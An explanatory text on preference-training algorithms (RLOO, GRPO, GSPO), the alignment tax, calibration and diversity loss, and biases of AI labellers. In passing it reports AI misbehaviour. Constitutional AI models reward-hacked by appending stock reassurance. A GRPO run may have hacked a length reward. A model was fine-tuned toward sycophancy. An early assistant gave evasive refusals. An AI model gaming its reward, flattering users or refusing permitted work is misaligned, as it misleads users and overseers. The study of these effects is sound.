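REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses a better baseline. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4, while the first has a baseline of 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67. The baseline reflects how hard the prompt is, without a separate model to estimate that difficulty.

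Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the value model but keeps PPO's clipping. It subtracts the whole group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The four advantages become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.5 would give the same advantages, so when the answers are nearly equal, GRPO can turn small errors in the reward into full-sized updates. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

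RLOO and GRPO save the memory a value model would take, but the policy has to generate several answers to every prompt, which increases sampling time.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the simpler algorithms with PPO on summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 judging the results against reference answers.

| | Summaries (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama 7B) | Average length, Llama dialogue (tokens) |
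|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |

The simpler algorithms won in every test, but the PPO result for Llama looks suspicious. Its answers of 16.5 tokens are barely a sentence long, and unusually short answers are one sign of a failed run. Xu and colleagues' tuned PPO won 57% of its comparisons with the preferred answers in the same dialogue dataset and tied 21%, although they used a newer Llama model. Part of RLOO's 32-point lead therefore probably came from a weak PPO baseline. The results still show that RLHF can work without a value model.

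### Collapses without a value model

GRPO has become the standard algorithm of this kind, mostly for training models to reason on problems with checkable answers, but it can also collapse. *R³L* (2026) reports a GRPO run on ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, in which the gradient spiked around step 190 as the collapse began. After step 200, the KL divergence from the reference model rose above 10.

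The largest reported failures involve the ratio that GRPO inherited from PPO. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe training collapses at Alibaba's Qwen team that often could not be reversed by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings. They argue that GRPO corrects each token's update using a ratio based on a single sample, which adds noise that builds up over long answers.

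The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, called experts. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, each update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same answer. A token's old and new probabilities then came partly from different parts of the network, which made their ratio unreliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a plain GRPO run on a mixture-of-experts model failed at step 10.

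The Qwen team's alternative, GSPO, averages the ratio over the whole answer and clips that average. The clipping range has to be far narrower, about 0.0004 instead of 0.2. Even so, if every token in a 1,000-token answer became 0.04% more likely, the whole answer would become 49% more likely. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GSPO trained stably and learned faster than GRPO, which needed an extra technique to train properly. They were testing their own method, but they also used it to train the Qwen3 models.

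Other comparisons don't consistently favour one algorithm. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models repeatedly with REINFORCE and GRPO. The score fell by more than 0.2 from its peak in 36% of the REINFORCE runs and 38% of the GRPO runs. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) rewarded models partly for shorter reasoning. Training was stable with RLOO, while GRPO cut the length by 65% and accuracy by 2.7 points. The GRPO result may be partly reward hacking, because the reward favoured shorter answers.

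Most of these studies used rewards that a program could check, and the models' answers were often much longer than a typical chat reply. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) is closer to RLHF. It trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, to give less biased answers, using a learned reward model whose labels came from AI judges. PPO's value model hardly improved, with its loss falling from 0.25 to 0.21. The reward's standard deviation averaged 0.143 under PPO and 0.067 under GRPO, and the GRPO model did best on all of the paper's bias tests. Reddy and colleagues take GRPO's smaller spread as a sign of stability, although rewards also vary less when a policy's answers become more alike.

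## How much capability does preference training cost?

Alignment training can make a model worse at things it could do before, even when the run is stable and the reward is sound. This loss is called the alignment tax, and it is measured as the model's score on a test before training minus its score afterwards. Reported taxes range from less than one point, averaged over five benchmarks, to nearly 18 points on one reading test. Both RLHF and DPO can lower scores, and SFT sometimes lowers them more than either. Some large models have scored higher after preference training, probably because they became better at using skills they already had.

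A lower score can mean that a model has lost knowledge or skill. It can also mean that the model has lost calibration, so its probabilities are misleading even though it is right as often as before. The model may have lost variety and give nearly the same answer every time, or it may decline to answer, as Anthropic's evasive early assistant did.

A model's willingness to answer can greatly change its test score even when its knowledge stays the same. OpenAI tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the largest PPO model gave true and informative answers 75% of the time. When OpenAI instructed the same model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, this fell to 38%, although 88% of its replies counted as true.

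### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with the models they trained from it. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter versions. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. The prompts included worked examples in every row except the last.

| | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
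|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP, no worked examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

Plain PPO lowered scores by 17.8 points on SQuADv2 and 13.4 on translation. Ouyang and colleagues worried that losses like these would encourage people to use more capable models that had no alignment training.

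Their remedy was to combine each PPO update with an update on ordinary text from GPT-3's training data. They used eight pieces of this text for every answer the policy generated, which doubled the training time. SQuADv2 returned to GPT-3's level and HellaSwag rose above it, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. But on DROP without worked examples, the model stayed 12 points below GPT-3. The SFT model had lost nearly as much there, so PPO may not have caused most of the damage. (PPO started from an SFT model trained with 10% pretraining text, so the SFT column may not show its exact starting point.)

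A stronger KL penalty didn't fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, even when the researchers raised it to 100 times its usual strength on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and measured the divergence from GPT-3 itself. The reward also fell sharply. One likely reason the scores didn't fully recover is that the penalty restrains the policy only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, and few of those resembled the benchmarks.

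Some of the measured loss may come from the scoring method. SQuADv2 and DROP award points for the overlap between the model's words and a short reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44" and the model writes "age group from 25 to 44", the usual formula gives it 67 points out of 100, even though the answer is right. A model that has learned to reply in fuller phrases could therefore lose points without getting worse at reading comprehension.

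### Averaging the old and new weights

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* tracked how OpenLLaMA-3B's abilities changed during training on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The model learned mainly by imitating the highest-scoring of several answers it had sampled. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

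They then tried to keep the reward while losing less capability. Stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights all reduced the tax, but also reduced the reward. The best trade in nearly every test came from averaging the weights of the models before and after preference training:

new weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

The developer can try different values of α without retraining. Averaging beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, although the replayed text was up to four times as large as the preference-training data. The replayed text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

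Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. The researchers therefore gave different parts of the network different values of α. For Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, but they show that reward and benchmark scores can sometimes improve together.

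### Imitation can cost more than preferences

Most developers now start from a model that someone else has trained to follow instructions. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, measured what such models lose in further training. They trained seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical material and compared them with the originals on 28 benchmarks. The benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, how reliably the models follow instructions and formats, and default behaviour such as how readily they answer.

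SFT caused much more drift than DPO. The two methods had used different data, so the researchers repeated the DPO experiment under matched training conditions. DPO then lowered the scores by 2.7% on average, compared with 12.7% for SFT. (These are percentages of the original scores, not points.)

Running DPO after SFT recovered some of the losses. In the Llama models, SFT lowered instruction following by 13.5%, and DPO reduced that loss to 1.7%. The models had probably kept much of the underlying ability, since they seem unlikely to have relearned so much of it from preference pairs.

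DPO also lowered performance across languages by around 9% in the model families most affected, and made the Llama models 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Such changes can go unnoticed when models are tested on only a few standard benchmarks. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge test and 0.7% higher on instruction following, but 16.4% lower on the multilingual tests.

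Thede and colleagues count some changes as forgetting that are not losses of ability. SFT made the Gemma models' answers 39% less verbose, which some users would welcome. It also made them 55% less likely to attempt requests with missing information, which may be sensible or annoying depending on the request. All seven models had already been through their developers' own training, so the results measure forgetting from additional training, not all the forgetting that occurs when a pretrained model is turned into an assistant.

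The study is less encouraging about remedies than the earlier work. Merging the old and new weights reduced forgetting but lost some of the improvement on legal tasks, as did training a small set of added weights. Replacing the legal data with general data helped some capabilities and hurt others.

### Fewer pairs, chosen more carefully

DPO can reduce capability more when it uses other data. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. They averaged its scores on five benchmarks for knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, coding and mathematics. They also measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one in held-out pairs.

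| Training data | Average benchmark score | Accuracy on held-out preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.9% | 61.6% |
| All 43,835 pairs | 71.5% | 65.4% |
| A random 5% | 74.8% | 64.8% |
| A chosen 5% | 76.0% | 66.3% |

Training on all the pairs lowered scores by 5.4 points on average. Knowledge fell by only 2.6 points, but instruction following fell by 9.9 and mathematics by 8.6.

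To choose the 5%, the researchers favoured pairs that met three conditions. First, the original model gave both answers similar probabilities per token, so training neither reinforced a strong preference nor had to overturn one. Second, the answers were similar in length, because the DPO loss sums the changes over every token and a large difference in length can outweigh the difference in quality. Third, the pair's vocabulary differed from that of the general benchmarks. When the researchers divided the pairs into fifths by the first condition, the tax rose from 0.08 points for the fifth with the most similar probabilities to 3.48 for the fifth with the least similar.

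Much of the benefit came from training on less data. Training on all of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs lowered general benchmark scores by 5.4 points, compared with 1.1 for a random 5% and 0.9 for the chosen 5%. The chosen pairs also raised preference accuracy more than the random ones, by 10.8 points compared with 7.0. Kim and colleagues used examples from the same general benchmarks to choose the pairs and tune the method, so the advantage might be smaller on unrelated tests.

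The method saves computation but not labels, because it needs to know which answer the labeller preferred. Choosing 5% of the helpfulness data at random would require only about 2,200 labels, which at $1 each would cost $2,200 instead of $44,000. Training on a random 5% achieved 84% of the full set's gain in preference accuracy. However, ranking two stored answers correctly is easier than writing a better one, so users may not see as large a share of the improvement.

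Repeated training doesn't necessarily cause a larger loss. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes models that went through several rounds of DPO with different objectives. A later round could weaken an earlier preference, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, depending on the objectives, their order and the strength of the signal.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80%. Researchers often measure the average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the expected calibration error. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 70 are right, the error is 0.2.

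According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing scores at least as well as admitting uncertainty.

Maximising a reward can produce overconfidence by itself. Suppose a model knows only that answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B the other 30%. If a right answer earns 1 and the model chooses A with probability p, its average reward is

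0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Suppose answer A is correct 70% of the time and a model chooses it with probability p. If reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, the expected reward is highest when p is 1, so the model learns to choose A every time. Its confidence rises to 100%, while its accuracy is 70%. Training the model to imitate correct answers gives the lowest loss at p = 0.7, the calibrated probability. A KL penalty keeps p below 1 in reinforcement learning, but not necessarily near 0.7.

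*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that SFT gave Qwen3-4B good calibration, while DPO and reinforcement learning on identical data made calibration worse. But the DPO pairs contained no human preferences. The rejected answer was a random wrong option or, for some tasks, an empty string. The experiment therefore shows how the training methods can affect calibration, but not how much ordinary preference labels damage it.

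Some miscalibration can predate reinforcement learning, and the damage from training can be modest. The maths models in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) became more overconfident during reinforcement learning, but their calibration errors exceeded 0.3 before it began. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Its calibration got slightly worse, but the change wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because the model was resistant to the training.

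Calibration is also easier to repair than lost knowledge. Temperature scaling, the usual method, divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by one number, chosen on held-out questions. This lowers the model's confidence without changing which answer it ranks first. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes learning the correction together with the task, and *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) changes GRPO's advantages to account for uncertainty. Temperature scaling may not help users who see only text, though. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that models also tend to overstate their confidence in words, and proposes a remedy that requires no retraining.

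### Many samples, one answer

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of answers at each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

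| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

SFT on examples written by two teacher models removed most of the Think model's variety. Instruct's SFT data came from more sources, which left more variety for DPO to remove. Looking only at Think could therefore lead researchers to attribute the loss to SFT, while looking only at Instruct's later stages could lead them to attribute it to DPO. The reinforcement learning used checkable rewards rather than a reward model trained on preferences, so these figures don't measure classic RLHF.

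Losing variety is partly a good thing, because some of the variety is in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss again using only correct answers. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it did not come from removing wrong answers. On one coding test, less than 10% remained.

The loss of variety reduces the benefit of asking a model the same question several times. On a set of school maths problems, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical. For creative writing, an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, even though variety had fallen by 63%. The trained models may still be worse for someone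 who wants 16 different ideas.

### Does the tax belong to RLHF?

The losses under DPO show that an alignment tax can occur without reinforcement learning. It is harder to say whether DPO or reinforcement learning causes larger losses. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* tested both PPO and DPO on OpenLLaMA-3B, but mainly to check that weight averaging worked with each. Thede and colleagues found that GRPO caused about as much average drift as DPO in their medium-sized models, but larger losses in following instructions and formats for some of them. They didn't test PPO.

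The methods can be compared more closely on the variety of their outputs. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B models trained to summarise Reddit posts and then tested on news articles. On a measure of how much the summaries differed in meaning, the SFT model scored 0.46, GRPO 0.35, DPO 0.24 and PPO 0.21. A different mix of SFT data reversed the order of the last two, with PPO at 0.25 and DPO at 0.21. These results cover one model and one kind of task, but they give no reason to think that DPO preserves variety better than PPO.

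None of these studies compares AI labels with human labels on capability benchmarks while keeping the model and the answers the same. Lee and colleagues kept the answers the same but measured how much people liked the results. Zhang's small model scored lower on a conversation test after training with AI labels and DPO, but the study had no matching model trained on human labels. It therefore remains unclear whether Constitutional AI or RLHF reduces capability more.

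Tuning complicates any such comparison, because the drop in score from a badly tuned PPO run, like the one that halved a coding model's score, can look like a severe alignment tax.

### Can the tax be negative?

Anthropic's researchers have argued that alignment can improve a large model's capabilities. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that modest interventions didn't harm large models. The following year, Bai and colleagues tested the effect of RLHF on average scores across seven benchmarks for knowledge, common sense and language. Small models got worse, often severely, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples. The researchers called these gains "alignment bonuses".

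The argument is that a pretrained model often has knowledge it doesn't use, because it continues the text instead of answering. Preference training teaches it to answer, so its score rises even if it learns no new facts.

Anthropic's own results support this explanation. When the prompt included worked examples, which show a pretrained model what to do, the large models did no better after RLHF than before. Bai and colleagues found a similar result for coding when they took models trained on Python code and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversations, which contained very little code. The 52-billion-parameter model then solved more programming problems, whether it had one attempt or a hundred. But with a couple of code examples in its prompt, the model without RLHF did slightly better still.

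The Olmo 3 results also suggest that the pretrained model already had much of the ability. It solved 56% of the school maths problems on the first attempt and 94% or more within 16 attempts. Think's training, which included SFT as well as preference training, mostly made it more reliable on problems that the pretrained model could sometimes solve.

The claim that larger models escape the tax is weaker. Anthropic collected its feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models learned from text unlike their own. The format of the multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters and still lost a lot under plain PPO, although mostly on reading and translation, which Anthropic's average left out. On HellaSwag, the one benchmark in both sets, InstructGPT lost 3 points with plain PPO and gained 3 with pretraining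 text. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting in models of up to 80 billion parameters.

The bonus from preference training is a real improvement for someone who types a plain question and reads the first answer, but a developer who can put worked examples in the prompt may get much of it without that training.

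## What goes wrong when an AI supplies the labels?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Biased labels err in the same direction rather than at random, so a reward model or a DPO policy learns the errors as if they were preferences.

Suppose each person picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three people is then right 84% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 95% of the time. Now suppose an AI judge always picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs. One label from this judge is more reliable than one from a person. But nine of its labels on the same pair are identical, so their majority vote is still right only 80% of the time. Labelling more pairs doesn't help either, because the judge is wrong on every pair in which the shorter answer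 is better, and those are the pairs that could have trained a reward model not to reward length.

The rule is only a tendency. Anthropic's crowdworkers showed a bias when they rewarded evasive replies, and an AI judge may change its choice when someone swaps the order of the answers.

### Stock reassurance and overconfident labels

Bai and colleagues' constitutional models could respond too harshly to harmful prompts when trained for too long. These models could also add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to red-team prompts. When one user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model clearly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more.

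This was reward hacking, and the AI's labels may have contributed to it. A judge instructed to pick what a polite and friendly person would say could easily prefer the warmer of two refusals. Each choice may be reasonable, but comparing two answers at a time can't show that a phrase becomes absurd when it appears in nearly every answer the model gives.

The labels could also be overconfident. In the basic version of the method, the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and training the reward model on them worked much better than training it on probabilities rounded to 0 or 1. But when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, the reasoning usually ended by naming the better answer, so the model then gave that answer a probability near 100%, even when the choice was close. Without a correction, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

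To address this, Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest end of it. Clamping to 20–80% improved the results slightly and 40–60% improved them further, so they used 40–60% for their main experiments.

The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why this helps. To reproduce a label with probability p, the reward model has to score the preferred answer higher by

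ln(p / (1 − p))

This gap is about 4.6 for a label of 99%, 1.39 for 80% and 0.41 for 60%. In the earlier sycophancy example, a gap of 0.41 could multiply the odds of agreeing with the user by about 58, and a gap of 4.6 by about 10²⁰. Real training stops far short of that, but unclamped labels still push the model much harder toward whatever the judge favors.

Clamping weakens both mistaken and correct labels, so it reduces the damage from a bias without removing it. It also discards information, because an obvious choice and a fairly close one may both end up at 60%. Sampling the reasoning several times and averaging the probabilities would keep some of that information. Bai and colleagues averaged five samples when they tested how well models could judge, and accuracy rose a little. However, each label then takes several times as much compute.

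Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction also seemed to help. So did drawing on 16 principles instead of one, though this doesn't remove a bias that the judge has under every principle. The researchers assessed most of these remedies by reading the models' answers, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### Order, length and familiar text

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured several biases in the AI judges of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. To test for a preference for length, they padded answers containing a list with a reworded copy of the list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

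GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish that models favour their own writing. A model may also favour its own answers because it writes and judges by the same standards. Either kind of preference would push the policy towards the judge's style during training.

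Order is the easiest of these biases to correct, because a developer can have each pair labeled in both orders and average the results, as Lee and colleagues did. Length and style have no equivalent fix. For those, the developer has to first suspect a particular feature, then rewrite answers so that only that feature changes.

A judge related to the policy may also share its factual errors. Suppose both come from a model whose training text ended in 2017. If asked who the president of South Africa is, the policy would answer "Jacob Zuma", and the judge would prefer that answer to one naming Cyril Ramaphosa. Running the judge again would produce the same wrong label. Some human labelers would also get this wrong, but others would know the current president or look it up.

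In Constitutional AI, the feedback model may share the policy's errors because Anthropic took both from the same series of pretrained models. In the version with written reasoning, the judge was the same helpful model that had written the first harmful answers. It still identified many of them as harmful, so a model can often judge better than it writes, but it can't correct an error that it makes in both writing and judging. An unrelated judge would help only where its errors differ from the policy's.

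### Constitutional AI on small open models

Zhang's replication on Llama 3-8B made the model less harmful but worse at conversation. Zhang also reported signs of collapse in the final model and suggested that a small model's rewritten answers may not be good enough to learn from. GPT-4o supplied the preference labels, so a weak labeller is an unlikely explanation.

*Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Constitutional AI as a baseline on models from different families, including Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. In their version, Llama 3.3 70B labelled pairs of answers using randomly chosen principles. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then used PPO to train each model against it. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with its answers before training, on 1,000 samples per task, and the researchers averaged the results of five runs.

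| Training method for Gemma 2B | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 79% | 85% | 75% |
| Opposite instructions, no judge (RLCD) | 83% | 87% | 77% |
| AI labels with reasoning, in both orders | 83% | 86% | 80% |
| Easy pairs first, then hard ones | 92% | 93% | 88% |

Constitutional AI clearly improved the small model. The method in the third row, which used no constitution, did at least as well on all three tasks, and on Llama 3 8B it beat Constitutional AI on harmlessness by 88% to 83%. That method also had the judge reason in writing and corrected for the order in which the judge saw the responses. The comparison therefore suggests that careful labelling matters at least as much as having a list of principles, but it doesn't show that principles are useless.

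The last row is Lin and colleagues' own method, which they designed after finding that AI labels are least reliable on close pairs. In a dataset of summaries, people had rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with them less often when they were less confident, and so did a reward model trained on AI labels. Some of the disagreement may be human error, since people also make more mistakes on close pairs.

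Lin and colleagues therefore began with pairs that didn't need a judge. They instructed a model to write one good answer and one bad one, and labelled each answer by the instruction that produced it. Later stages paired a good or bad answer with an ordinary one, and only the final stage paired two ordinary answers and had an AI label them. All the methods used the same number of training pairs, so the higher scores didn't come from extra data. But GPT-4o was the only judge of the results, and it may favour some of the same kinds of answers as the labelling model.

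### How much of the gain comes from a stronger model?

In both replications, a much stronger model labelled the answers of a small one. The small model might improve because preference labels are a good way to learn, or simply because a stronger model was involved. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. At the time, developers of open models often began with SFT on answers from GPT-3.5 and then had the stronger GPT-4 label preferences.

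The researchers trained several families of open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, on the same prompts in three ways:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to every prompt
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the rest with GPT-4's labels
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to every prompt, with no preference training

GPT-4 then compared the finished models' answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Preference training beat imitation of GPT-3.5, sometimes by more than 10 percentage points. But imitating GPT-4 without preference training did as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 wrote the SFT answers and also supplied the labels, preference training added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

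A simulation with 100 possible answers of known quality illustrates one possible reason. A strong teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. Imitating 500,000 of the teacher's answers gave better results than learning from 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of the student's. The labels could only favour the best of the student's own answers, and the student hardly ever produced one as good as the teacher's typical answer.

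The benefit also depended on the model being trained. Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's labels, so Sharma and colleagues trained it on pairs built with Mistral 7B's answers. Its win rate was 47.6%, compared with 45.0% on pairs built with its own answers. Mistral 7B reached 68.5% on Llama's pairs and 71.1% on its own. Training Llama on Mistral's pairs therefore closed little of the gap between the two models.

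GPT-4's role as the final judge complicates these results. If it favours text that resembles its own, models that imitate it have an advantage. But the preference-trained models had learned from choices GPT-4 made with the same judging instructions, so one might have expected them to win. The study also used only DPO for preference training, not reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

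Not every gain from AI feedback comes from using a stronger labeller. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, labels from a model no larger than the policy improved summaries almost as much as labels from a much larger one. Anthropic's original experiment also didn't rely on a stronger model from elsewhere.

Sharma and colleagues also caution against applying their result to human labels, since people may not write very good answers when paid to produce thousands of them. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but having an AI compare two answers can cost more than having it write one, because it has to read both answers as well as the prompt. A developer with access to a stronger model should therefore try training on its answers before paying for its preferences.

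### Judging research proposals

AI judges have more trouble when there is no agreed way to check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would match them 77% of the time.

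Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and could then revise their scores.

Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. After discussion, agreement was 68% among judgements that researchers reported making with strong confidence. The benchmark uses only these judgements, and only pairs whose scores differ by at least two points.

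Recordings of the discussions help explain why agreement began so low. About 32% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work, all of which a conversation can fix. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Collecting more labels can average out the misreadings, but not the differences in what researchers value.

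High-quality labels of this kind take a lot of work. Each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring the proposals for five questions and another hour discussing them. With four researchers per question, that comes to about 90 hours for 92 usable pairs.

#### What the models got wrong

Most of the other models scored too close to 50% to distinguish them from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the true margin may be wider because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. More reasoning effort raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but most models didn't show a similar improvement.

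Some of the errors were systematic. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged the probabilities from both orders before scoring, but the models most affected by order still tended to do worse.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications seemed to be based on this criterion, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points.

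Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs from different questions. If Baig and colleagues calculated both figures in the same way, its overall score of 60% means it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. Random guessing would usually do better. Eighteen pairs are too few to be conclusive, but they matter most for preference training, which nearly always compares two answers to the same prompt. If a judge is usually wrong on such pairs, averaging more of its labels would make the result worse.

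The choice of proposals may also have made the test harder for AI. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and helped select them, so the final set probably excluded any it could recognise as bad. The remaining differences may be ones that similar models tend to miss. But OpenAI's models did no better, so a weakness specific to Anthropic's models can't fully explain the result.

A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and Fable 5. The researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might raise both scores, but nobody knows whether it would close the gap between them.

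AI systems do much better when they can see the results of their choices. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended machine-learning problems, and a separate coding agent ran each experiment and reported back. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, with a 95% confidence interval for its advantage of 1.15 to 4.37 times. Designing experiments with feedback is a different skill from ranking untested proposals, but the contrast suggests that a model can label research proposals poorly without lacking research ability in general.

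### Sending people the pairs where they help most

The main reply to these problems is that a developer can use both human and AI labellers for the same dataset. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a way to decide which pairs should go to people and which to an AI. A team at Ai2 collected labels from both people and GPT-4 for the pairs in MultiPref, trained reward models on different mixtures of the two, and tested each model on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks answers correctly.

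From these results, the team fitted a formula that predicts a mixture's score from the kinds of pairs people labelled, such as pairs with long prompts or very similar answers. They could then predict the scores of many mixtures and train a reward model only on the most promising one. With people labelling about 37% of the pairs, the reward model did better than one trained entirely on human labels. The team found similar results on other datasets, including HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm.

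At $1 per human label and $0.01 per AI label, labelling 10,000 pairs this way would cost about $3,760 instead of $10,000. But the developer first needs a dataset labelled by both people and an AI to learn where each does better, so the saving comes on new data where the same patterns apply.

Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple pairs may not need a person, while very complex ones may be just as hard for people as for an AI. This may explain why Lee and colleagues gained nothing from combining human and AI labels for summaries, since they didn't choose which pairs should get which kind of label. Their work is also a reason to be cautious about RewardBench scores, because the better policy was trained with their less accurate reward model.

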